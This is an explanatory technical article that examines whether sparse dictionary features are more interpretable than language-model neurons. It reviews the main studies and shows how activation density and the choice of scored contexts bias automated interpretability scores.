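# Are Sparse Dictionary Features More Interpretable than Neurons? Confounds in the Comparison

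## What is being compared, and how is interpretability scored?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. In a language model, which reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens, the two main candidates for those parts are neurons and dictionary features. Neurons are components that the network has from the start, while researchers obtain dictionary features by training a second network on the first one's internal signals. Since 2023 several groups have reported that dictionary features are easier to interpret than neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trace the field's move to dictionaries largely to such results. Most of the evidence consists of scores. A language model writes a short description of what a neuron or dictionary feature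 responds to, and a test measures how well the description predicts the behaviour of that neuron or feature. We call anything that receives such a score a "unit".

### Neurons

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers that each update a list of numbers for every token. One part of each layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer, works on one token at a time. It takes the token's list $x$, computes a longer list of intermediate numbers, and turns these into an update. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers. In the simplest version,

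$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$ come from training and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Many recent models use a gated form, which Shabalin and Piotrowski write as $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$. Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are two separate weighted sums of the input and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually a smooth one. A gated neuron can be negative as well as positive, and with a smooth $\sigma$ it is hardly ever exactly zero.

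Many neurons stand for more than one thing, which makes a network harder to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit with a single meaning monosemantic.

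### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gives the best-known explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In an MLP layer, that means more concepts than neurons. Each concept then corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, so it doesn't need its own neuron.

For example, suppose two concepts, with strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$ (zero when absent), share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that takes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for the first concept and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second gets both right unless both are present. If each occurs independently on 1% of tokens, they occur together on one token in 10,000, or about half a percent of the tokens where either occurs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as two concepts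 sharing one dimension become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of their variance, while no linear decoder recovers more than half of either's.

The same trade-off applies in higher dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any further directions overlap with others, and a reading of one concept also picks up concepts with overlapping directions. This interference is tolerable when few concepts are present at once. A neuron is one axis of the space, so it responds to every concept whose direction has a component along that axis, and those concepts may be unrelated.

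Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that this could happen if a network's concept directions were perpendicular to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two of the four, the model always splits its probability between two tokens. The loss is then only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

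So the case for dictionaries starts from a hypothesis about how networks store concepts, and a polysemantic neuron does not by itself confirm that hypothesis. Neurons can also be useful without a dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

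### Sparse dictionaries

If concepts are directions that are rarely active, one can try to recover them by looking for a large set of directions of which only a few are needed to rebuild the network's activations on any token. That set is a sparse dictionary. The usual way to learn one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries passes through an encoder and a decoder:

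$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The vector $f$ has $m$ entries, usually many more than $n$. Each entry is the activation of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

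The squared term penalises poor reconstruction over the dataset $X$. The other term penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Neither term measures whether the resulting features make sense to people. Researchers hope that they do, and use interpretability scores to check.

In this work $x$ was the vector of 512 neuron activations, and the dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. Other researchers train SAEs elsewhere in the network, often on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Several newer designs replace the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active features. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than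 others. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) counts BatchTopK among the state-of-the-art designs.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder form as an SAE, but it takes an MLP layer's input and learns to predict that layer's output. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes activations at a single point in the model.

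### How often a unit is active

The standard measure of a dictionary's sparsity is L0, the number of features active on a token, averaged over tokens. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) used residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 66, depending on the layer.

L0 describes a whole dictionary. For a single unit the corresponding quantity is its activation density, the fraction of tokens on which it is active:

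$$p_i = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } a_i \neq 0}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

The densities of all the features in a dictionary add up to its L0, so the average density is L0 divided by the number of features. With an L0 of 50 and 131,000 features, the average feature is active on about one token in 2,600. Bricken and colleagues put the typical density of their features between one in a thousand and one in a million.

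Neurons are active far more often than features. On random text from the same small model, 54% of the neurons' activations were zero on average, so the neurons were active on 46% of tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, such a neuron fires about 4,600 times, while a feature with a density of one in a thousand fires ten times. Features were active on 12% of tokens in those texts, which is hard to reconcile with the densities given elsewhere in the paper but still much lower than the figure for neurons. Almost every activation of a gated neuron is nonzero, so counting nonzero values is nearly meaningless and researchers have to choose a cut-off. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep roughly the 50 largest activations in the layer on each token and treat the other neurons as off.

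### Explain, then score

No one can inspect hundreds of thousands of units by hand, so *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used language models to inspect them. Later studies of both neurons and dictionaries have mostly followed the same general method. The settings below are those of Paulo and colleagues.

1. Run the model under study over a large body of text and record each unit's activation on every token. They used 10 million tokens.
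2. For one unit, pick contexts (short stretches of text) in which it is active, mark the active tokens and note how strong they are. They took 40 contexts of 32 tokens each.
3. Give these to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short explanation of what the marked tokens have in common.
4. Give the explanation to a language model acting as scorer, together with other contexts whose activations it does not see. Ask it to predict where the unit is active, and compare the answers with the record.

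The score applies to the unit and its explanation together. A low score can mean that the unit mixes unrelated things, that the explainer or scorer is weak, or that the unit's meaning lies in its effects. For example, Paulo and colleagues describe a dictionary feature that makes the model output words related to reputation. The contexts that activate it show no simple pattern, and its explanation scored only 0.6 on the detection test described below.

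**Simulation** is the original test. The scorer predicts an activation $s_t$ for every token $t$, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations $a_t$:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, s)}{\mathrm{sd}(a)\,\mathrm{sd}(s)}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and uninformative guessing scores 0 on average, however many active and inactive contexts the test contains. If the scorer predicts the same value everywhere, the correlation is undefined, and Bricken and colleagues record it as 0. When OpenAI ran the method on all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, with GPT-4 writing the explanations, just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Many neurons fire strongly so rarely that a small random sample would miss their strong activations. The original study therefore also used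 top-and-random sampling, which scores each neuron on a mix of random contexts and the contexts that activate it most strongly (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*).

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer must predict an activation for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI, an open research group, proposed two tests that take less compute, in which the scorer only answers yes or no.

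In **detection**, the scorer receives the explanation and a shuffled handful of contexts, some that activate the unit and some that don't, and labels each context as active or inactive. It does not have to identify which token activates the unit.

In **fuzzing**, the scorer sees each context with some tokens marked and judges whether the unit is active on those tokens. To make the wrong examples, EleutherAI took contexts that activate the unit and marked randomly chosen inactive tokens in them, matching the number of active tokens in an average example.

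Both scores are accuracies, so with equal numbers of right and wrong examples, random guessing would score about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues checked this by pairing units with random explanations, and the median score was 0.51 on each test. But EleutherAI's fuzzing test had 50 correctly marked examples and 20 incorrectly marked ones for each unit, so a scorer that always answered "correct" would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, which gives that scorer 0.5.

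### One unit, three scores

Suppose a unit fires strongly on the word "match" in writing about sport, weakly on the word "referee", and not at all on the match that lights a candle. The explainer, given mostly examples that activate the unit strongly, produces the explanation "the word 'match'". This is too broad because it includes the match that lights a candle, and too narrow because it excludes "referee". In this example, the scorer applies the explanation literally.

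Suppose simulation is scored on 640 tokens of test text, the number that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used for each unit. The sporting "match" occurs five times, each with activation 8, "referee" occurs once with activation 2, and a candle "match" occurs once with activation 0. The scorer predicts 8 for all six matches and 0 for everything else. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.91. Nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from the wrong prediction for the candle match. Missing "referee" lowers the correlation by less than 0.01, because a weak activation contributes little to a correlation that strong ones dominate.

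Suppose detection is scored on 100 active contexts, spread evenly over the unit's range of activation strengths, and 100 inactive contexts drawn at random. The weakest 20 active contexts are about referees, and two of the inactive ones mention a candle match. The scorer accepts 80 of the active contexts and rejects 98 of the inactive ones, so it is right on 178 of 200, an accuracy of 0.89.

Fuzzing uses only active contexts, so none of them mentions a candle. In 100 of them the correct words are marked, and in another 100 other words are marked. The scorer accepts the 80 correctly marked contexts in which "match" is marked, wrongly rejects the 20 in which "referee" is marked, and rejects all 100 incorrectly marked contexts. In total, 180 of the 200 judgments are correct, which gives a score of 0.90.

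Now compare a better explanation, "the word 'match' in text about sport", on the same material.

| Explanation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The word 'match'" | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| "The word 'match' in text about sport" | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Uninformative | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Simulation separates the two explanations only because the test text happened to include a candle match. Detection barely separates them, and fuzzing cannot separate them at all.

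Scores can disagree more widely on real units. Paulo and colleagues found a dictionary feature, explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information, that scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The explanation identified the right kind of word but gave too little detail about the contexts. Another feature, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulating model had to predict which parts of the address were active. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. Any claim that one group of units is more interpretable than another should therefore name the score used.

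### What counts as a confound

If we draw the imaginary unit's 100 active contexts only from its strongest activations, all of them contain the word "match". The broad explanation's detection score then rises from 0.89 to 0.99, even though neither the unit nor the explanation has changed.

In a comparison of neurons with dictionary features, a confound is a difference between the two groups of units, or in how researchers treat them, that changes the scores for reasons other than interpretability. The groups differ in activation density, for example, and researchers may choose contexts or select units to score differently for each group. A confound can favour either group. If a researcher scored dictionary features on their strongest contexts and neurons across their whole activation range, two identical units could receive scores ten points apart.

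## On what evidence does the claim rest?

Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Cunningham and colleagues published the first in September 2023, after Hoagy Cunningham had reported an initial comparison on a forum that July. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published the second in October. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to one of Anthropic's commercial models. All three groups found dictionary features more interpretable than the alternatives. Later papers repeat the finding, sometimes with a qualification, as when Paulo and colleagues call SAE features "potentially" more monosemantic. None of the three groups compared features with neurons that fire equally often.

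### Features against other directions in the residual stream

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. There the activations on each token form a list of 512 or 1,024 numbers. These coordinates aren't MLP neurons, and there is little reason to expect any single one of them to mean something. The team set its dictionary features against four alternatives:

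- the coordinates themselves;
- random directions;
- directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which are perpendicular to each other and capture as much of the variance as possible;
- directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are least like a bell curve.

For each method, they scored 150 units by simulation, with top-and-random sampling. GPT-4 explained each unit from five 64-token fragments that activated it strongly. From that explanation, GPT-3.5 predicted the unit's activations on five more strong fragments and five random ones. Each random fragment had to contain some variation in the unit's activation, and they skipped any unit with fewer than 20 such fragments among 50,000.

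The paper plots the mean scores as bars with 95% intervals but doesn't list their values. In the early layers, the dictionary features scored far above all four alternatives. Their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 ICA had roughly caught up, and in the final layer the dictionary brought little improvement. The team suggested that SAEs may work less well in late layers, or that late features are harder to explain from input text because they are often best understood by their effect on the output.

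The absolute scores could be modest. The first five features in the layer-1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, which averages 0.31. If all 150 features varied as much as these five (a standard deviation of 0.28), the 95% interval around their mean would be about ±0.045, narrow enough to establish a gap of 0.1 between two methods. But this interval covers only the sampling error from which units the researchers drew. A difference in density or in the choice of contexts would shift the mean without widening the interval.

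The team ran two checks on such differences. In the first, they scored every method on random fragments alone. All scores fell, but the dictionary features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. The team argued that this test, if anything, understates the features' interpretability, because a rarely firing unit has few activations to predict in a small random sample.

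The other check concerned sparsity. A PCA direction counts as active on everything to one side of a plane through the origin, while an SAE feature has a negative bias and so is active only beyond a threshold. To correct for this, the team let only $K$ of the PCA or ICA directions be active on any token. They set $K$ to the average number of active features in a dictionary with as many features as the stream has dimensions. This closed at most a small fraction of the gap, which is evidence that sparsity alone does not produce high scores. However, the team ran this check only on PCA and ICA, not on neurons.

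They also found that dictionaries with fewer features than the stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. So high scores alone can't show that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

### Features against the neurons of the same layer

The same team's evidence on MLP neurons is thinner and appears in an appendix. They describe the results as mixed. Many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score.

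Bricken and colleagues made the fuller comparison. Their SAE took the neuron activations of the one-layer model as input, so features and neurons were two descriptions of the same activations. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Before the analysis, they removed 168 that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, which left 3,636.

They trusted human judgment more than any automatic measure, so one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. For each unit Jermyn formed an interpretation and then rated:

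- confidence in the interpretation, from 0 to 3;
- how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, from 0 to 5;
- how well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fitted it, from 0 to 3;
- how specific the interpretation was, from 0 to 3.

A unit could still get a point if some of its promoted tokens did not fit, as long as those tokens were clearly weaker than the rest. The maximum total was 14, and the team considered a unit scoring above 8 quite interpretable.

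The examples came from 11 evenly spaced bands between zero and the unit's maximum activation, and Jermyn scored each band separately. The team sampled across bands because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one inspects only their strongest examples. Jermyn scored 412 bands across 162 units, or about two and a half bands per unit. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it. The median for features, which the paper gives per band, was 12.

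A gap of 12 points out of 14 is hard to attribute to chance, but it rests on the judgment of one person, who had also helped write the rubric. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because neurons in this model fire so much more often than features that their examples probably looked different even without labels.

Evenly spaced bands also give strong activations more weight than they have in ordinary text, where weak activations are usually far more common. This matters because the features were less consistent with their interpretations at low activations. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens that strongly activated one Arabic-script feature, but only 25% of those that barely activated it. The team acknowledged that such a pattern could mean the features are "not quite right", for instance because a learned direction lies at a slight angle to the ideal one.

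In a larger test, Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time, wrote an explanation of each unit from 49 examples and then used it to predict the unit's activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. Thirty examples came from across the unit's activation range, ten were random, and twenty contained the unit's most strongly activating tokens in different contexts. The score was a rank correlation, which compares the order of the predicted and true activations. Features again scored much higher than neurons.

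The team had moved away from top-and-random sampling because, for sparse units that are silent on most random text, the test mostly measures whether the scorer can tell strong activations from zero. This problem applies in part to the main scores of Cunningham and colleagues, which used the same sampling except that every random fragment contained some activation.

Bricken and colleagues regarded purely random text as the most principled basis for a score, and they tried to correct for their own departure from it. In the corrected version, each token from a random example has a weight of 1. A token from an activation band has the weight

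$$w = p \times q,$$

where $p$ is the unit's activation density and $q$ is the share of its activations that fall in that band. Take a feature with a density of one in a thousand. The ten random examples contain 90 tokens, with a total weight of 90. The remaining 450 tokens can weigh at most 0.001 each, or 0.45 together. More than 99% of the weight therefore falls on random tokens, and among 90 of those the feature would fire 0.09 times on average.

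With this correction, many features scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores fell relatively less. The team argued that the corrected score rewards explanations that rule out nearly everything and severely penalizes even a small rate of false alarms, while neurons still have many activations to predict. They did not conclude that the features were uninterpretable. That seems right, but it also means the size of the features' lead depends on how the test mixes active and random text.

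Two smaller problems could have affected the automated scores. The prompts included eight human-written examples, all about dictionary features, which may have biased Claude toward treating units as sparse and single-themed. Claude also sometimes failed to mark off its final explanation, so the scorer received its whole chain of reasoning, which could leak specific words. This happened for 19% of neurons and 13% of features, so any benefit would have favored the neurons, but the team found no significant difference in scores.

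The last test checked whether a unit's explanation also predicts the unit's effect on the model's output. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, and a unit raises some logits and lowers others. Claude received a unit's explanation and 100 tokens, and judged which tokens would plausibly come next when the unit fires. Half of the tokens were random, and the other half ranked between 10th and 60th among those whose logits the unit raises most. Claude's accuracy averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

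The gap is smaller than in the human ratings, but I would give it more weight than its size suggests. The scoring doesn't use activations, so rare firing cannot raise the score directly. Density could still affect the score indirectly, because Claude wrote the explanations from activating examples and a list of promoted tokens.

### Residual-stream features against MLP neurons

Templeton and colleagues published their study in May 2024 and posted it to arXiv two years later. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, so even in the smallest SAE the average feature fired on fewer than one token in 3,400.

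The team compared these features with MLP neurons in three ways. They inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features, and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things. They report neither blinding nor ratings for this inspection. They also ran the automated activation test from the earlier Anthropic study on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, with Claude 3 Opus as explainer and scorer. The features scored significantly higher on average.

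In the third comparison, Claude 3 Opus rated specificity by reading text on which a unit was active and scoring how well the unit's explanation matched it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the explanation cleanly identifies the activating text). Features again scored significantly higher than neurons, which this time came from the previous layer. Because the rating uses only text that activates the unit, a unit could score 3 throughout and still fail to activate on most occurrences of its supposed concept. The team said they had found sensitivity, which would capture such failures, harder to measure.

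Specificity also depends on which activations one looks at. The team's best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that when this feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that the meaning of the largest activations matters most because those activations influence the model most.

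A bigger difficulty is that the features came from the residual stream and the neurons from MLP layers. The team compared the two because every earlier MLP layer adds to the residual stream, so a feature there might simply copy an earlier neuron, in which case the dictionary would have found nothing new. But the comparison changes both the location in the model and the use of a dictionary. The residual stream also carries the output of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Features there may score higher because the residual stream itself holds clearer concepts, and the study cannot separate that effect from the effect of the dictionary.

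### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Units compared | Density matched? | Contexts scored | Units scored | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, main test | Features and other directions, all in the residual stream | No, except a rough match for PCA and ICA in a separate check | Five strong and five random fragments | 150 per method | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 |
| Same study, MLP test | Features and neurons of the same MLP layer | No | Strong and random, and random only | Not stated | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 |
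| Bricken and colleagues, human ratings | Features and neurons of the same MLP layer | No | Evenly spaced activation bands | 162 in total | One author, blind |
| Same study, activation test | As above | No | Half from activation bands, the rest random or out of context | Not stated | Claude 2 |
| Same study, output test | As above | No | None; 50 promoted and 50 random tokens | Not stated | Claude 2 |
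| Templeton and colleagues, inspection | Residual-stream features and MLP neurons | No | Not stated | 50 of each | The team, no blinding reported |
| Same study, activation test | As above | No | As in the earlier Anthropic test | 100 of each | Claude 3 Opus |
| Same study, specificity | Residual-stream features and neurons of the previous layer | No | Only text that activates the unit | Not stated | Claude 3 Opus |

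### Three versions of the claim

People draw three different claims from these results:

1. Dictionary features score higher than neurons on average.
2. Dictionary features are more interpretable because their directions are better.
3. Dictionary features capture concepts that no neuron carries.

The first claim is only about scores, so it can be true whatever causes the gap. All three studies support it for units compared without adjustment, though Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionary features had little advantage over other directions in the last layer they tested.

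The second claim is about the cause. Within one layer, both kinds of unit fit the same formula,

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(d \cdot x - \theta),$$

where $x$ is the list of neuron activations, $d$ is a direction and $\theta$ is a threshold. For a ReLU neuron, $d$ picks out a single entry of $x$ and $\theta$ is zero. For a feature, training sets both, and a higher threshold makes any unit fire more rarely. Suppose that features average 0.60 on some test and neurons 0.30, but that neurons average 0.55 once researchers raise their thresholds until they fire as rarely as the features. The first claim would still hold for ordinary neurons, by 0.30. Only 0.05 of that gap would be left for better directions to explain.

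The check with PCA and ICA is the closest any of the three studies comes to testing this. It favours the dictionary, as does the output test by Bricken and colleagues, but neither compares features with MLP neurons of equal density.

The third claim doesn't depend on average scores. A dictionary could score no better than the neurons overall and still contain a few hundred features for concepts that can't be seen in any single neuron, or it could score much better while only giving cleaner versions of what the neurons already show. The early evidence consists of individual cases, such as the Arabic feature, for which Bricken and colleagues found no matching neuron, and Templeton and colleagues' finding that few features closely track any one neuron. Bricken and colleagues studied four features in detail, including the Arabic one, and chose all four because they were easy to analyse.

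## Why do the usual scores favour units that fire rarely?

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the neurons were active on 46% of tokens, while a typical dictionary feature was active on one in a thousand or fewer. This difference affects the comparison because most interpretability scores depend on how often a unit fires as well as how good its explanation is. The size of the effect varies between scores, and in one case the effect is reversed.

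### Correlation, when the explanation is right

Suppose a unit is active on a fraction $p$ of the scored tokens. Its nonzero activations have mean $m$ and standard deviation $cm$, so $c$ is their spread relative to their mean. The explanation tells the scorer exactly when the unit is active but nothing about how strongly, so the scorer predicts $s = 1$ on active tokens and $s = 0$ on the rest. Then

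$$\mathrm{cov}(a,s) = pm - p \cdot pm = mp(1-p),$$

$$\mathrm{sd}(s) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(a) = m\sqrt{p(1-p+c^2)},$$

and the simulation score is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,s)}{\mathrm{sd}(a)\,\mathrm{sd}(s)} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+c^2}} .$$

The mean cancels, which leaves only the density and the relative spread.

| Active share of scored tokens | Score if $c = 0.5$ | Score if $c = 1$ |
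|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 46% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The explanation is equally good in every row. It perfectly predicts whether a unit fires, but not how strongly. That covers most of the variation in activations when the unit is nearly always silent, but not when it is nearly always active, because most of the variation is then between weak and strong firing.

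For units like those in the one-layer model, the effect is modest. A feature gains 0.07 over a neuron with $c = 0.5$, and 0.12 with $c = 1$. (Bricken and colleagues used a rank correlation, which would give somewhat different figures.) The curve is also nearly flat below 10%, so top-and-random sampling makes little difference here, even though it raises a rare unit's share of active tokens. The penalty becomes severe only for units that are almost always on. Gated neurons are the extreme case. If their positive and negative values roughly cancel, the mean is close to zero, $c$ is very large, and knowing when the neuron is nonzero adds almost nothing to the score.

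The spread of a unit's nonzero values can matter more than its density. A ReLU neuron whose input follows a bell curve centred on zero is active half the time. Its nonzero values have $c \approx 0.76$, and a perfect on-or-off explanation scores 0.68. If the neuron instead fires only on inputs more than two standard deviations above zero, it is active on 2.3% of tokens, and the score depends on how the surviving values are treated. If the threshold is subtracted from them, as a negative bias does, many end up close to zero, $c$ rises to 0.91, and the score reaches only 0.74. If they keep their full size, they lie close together, $c$ falls to 0.14, and the score rises to 0.99. Top-k neurons keep surviving values at full size, and so do features from JumpReLU SAEs, which zero only the activations below a threshold.

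### Correlation, when the explanation is too broad

Real explanations also raise false alarms. Let the explanation cover every active token and some inactive ones, so that the scorer predicts activity on a larger fraction $q$ of tokens. The same derivation gives

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p+c^2)}} .$$

Suppose the explanation wrongly covers 5% of the inactive tokens, and $c = 0.5$. For a neuron active on half of all tokens, the score falls from 0.82 to 0.78. For a feature active on one token in a thousand, it falls from 0.89 to 0.12, because false positives outnumber real firings by fifty to one.

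On ordinary text, correlation favours rare units only when their explanations produce almost no false alarms. Otherwise it favours common ones. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern when they reweighted their test to resemble random text and many features' scores fell close to zero. When a test contains few random tokens, a broad explanation can produce few false alarms, so most of this penalty disappears.

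### Detection against random contexts

Detection depends on two rates. Recall, $r$, is the share of active contexts that the explanation covers, and the false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of inactive contexts that it wrongly covers. With equal numbers of active and inactive contexts the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r + 1 - f).$$

Neither rate depends on how common the unit is. Precision does. It is the share of the contexts covered by the explanation that really activate the unit, and if the unit is active in a fraction $\pi$ of all contexts, then

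$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a feature responds to one rule of cricket and is active in 0.05% of contexts. Its explanation is "text about sport", which is true of 5% of all text, including every context where the feature fires. Recall is 1 and the false-alarm rate is just under 5%, so the detection score is about 0.975. The explanation's precision would be 1% on real text, but it is about 95% in a test of 100 active and 100 inactive contexts, because active contexts are a thousand times more common in the test.

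No neuron that fires often can have an explanation this bad with a score this good. To see why, we need its density in contexts, not tokens. If firings are independent, a unit with token density $p$ is active somewhere in a 32-token window with probability

$$\pi = 1 - (1-p)^{32}.$$

| Token density | Windows with at least one firing | Detection score if the explanation covers twice as many windows as it should |
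|---|---|---|
| 0.0016% (1 in 64,000) | 0.05% | 0.9997 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.98 |
| 1% | 28% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 81% | (impossible) |

The explanations in the last column all have 50% precision and perfect recall. Their scores differ only because the extra windows make up a tiny share of the inactive text for a rare unit and a large share for a common one. At a token density of 5%, the broadest possible explanation, "any text", would be right 81% of the time and score 0.5. The cricket explanation is right 1% of the time but scores 0.975.

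Assuming that firings are independent usually overstates the number of active windows, because real firings cluster. A feature for Korean, for example, fires many times in a Korean passage and nowhere else. At a token density of 0.1%, the true share of active windows can be anywhere from 0.1%, if the unit fires on every token of each active window, to 3.2%, if no window contains more than one firing. But clustering would have to be extreme to leave enough inactive windows for testing the neurons of the one-layer model with detection. At a density of 46%, independent firing would leave about three windows in a billion inactive, so one would not expect to find even one among the roughly 312,000 windows in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues collected.

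Fuzzing has a similar weakness when a unit fires on one token per context, because a randomly chosen wrong token rarely fits even a vague explanation. When many tokens are marked, the relation between score and firing density is less simple, because the scorer is supposed to reject an example if any marked token does not fit.

The designers of these tests know about this problem. EleutherAI wrote that its scores were "biased toward recall", that random counterexamples give only a weak signal about precision, and that this gets worse as features become sparser. Paulo and colleagues add that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. If a feature fires on a word only in certain settings, random inactive contexts will rarely contain the word, so they cannot show whether the explanation identifies the right setting. Both groups suggest drawing counterexamples from contexts where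 similar features fire. This would make the test harder for features, but they proposed it to improve explanations of features, not to make comparisons with neurons fair.

### Which scores fall when the explanation is wrong

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 evaluation measures detect concept labels that are too narrow or too broad. They used units with known correct concepts, in vision and language models. To make a concept too narrow, they deleted half of its positive labels at random (the missing-labels test). To make it too broad, they added false positives until it covered twice as many inputs (the extra-labels test). A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. To pass, a measure's score had to fall by more than 0.001 at least 90% of the time on both tests, for real units and for simulated ones that match a concept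 perfectly.

These are the results for real units:

| Measure | Fell when half the labels were missing | Fell when the labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% |

Only five measures passed: correlation, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), cosine similarity, intersection over union (the number of inputs in both the active and labelled sets, divided by the number in either) and the area under the precision–recall curve. AUC, a common measure of how well a score ranks positive examples above negative ones, failed.

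Rarity explains most of the failures. For concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall fell when the number of positive labels was doubled. For rarer concepts, the drop in measures such as accuracy and AUC shrank towards zero. The detection score follows the same pattern. Broadening a perfect explanation to cover twice as many contexts lowers the score by $\pi / (2(1-\pi))$, which is less than 0.001 for any unit active in fewer than about 0.2% of contexts.

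Detection with equal numbers of active and inactive contexts is balanced accuracy, so the 54% applies to it directly. The results also bear on the early automated comparisons, which relied on correlation with top-and-random sampling or on rank correlation over a similar mixture, because both kinds of measure failed. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues checked how consistently each measure ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones for units whose function is known. Plain correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while correlation with top-and-random sampling scored 0.66.

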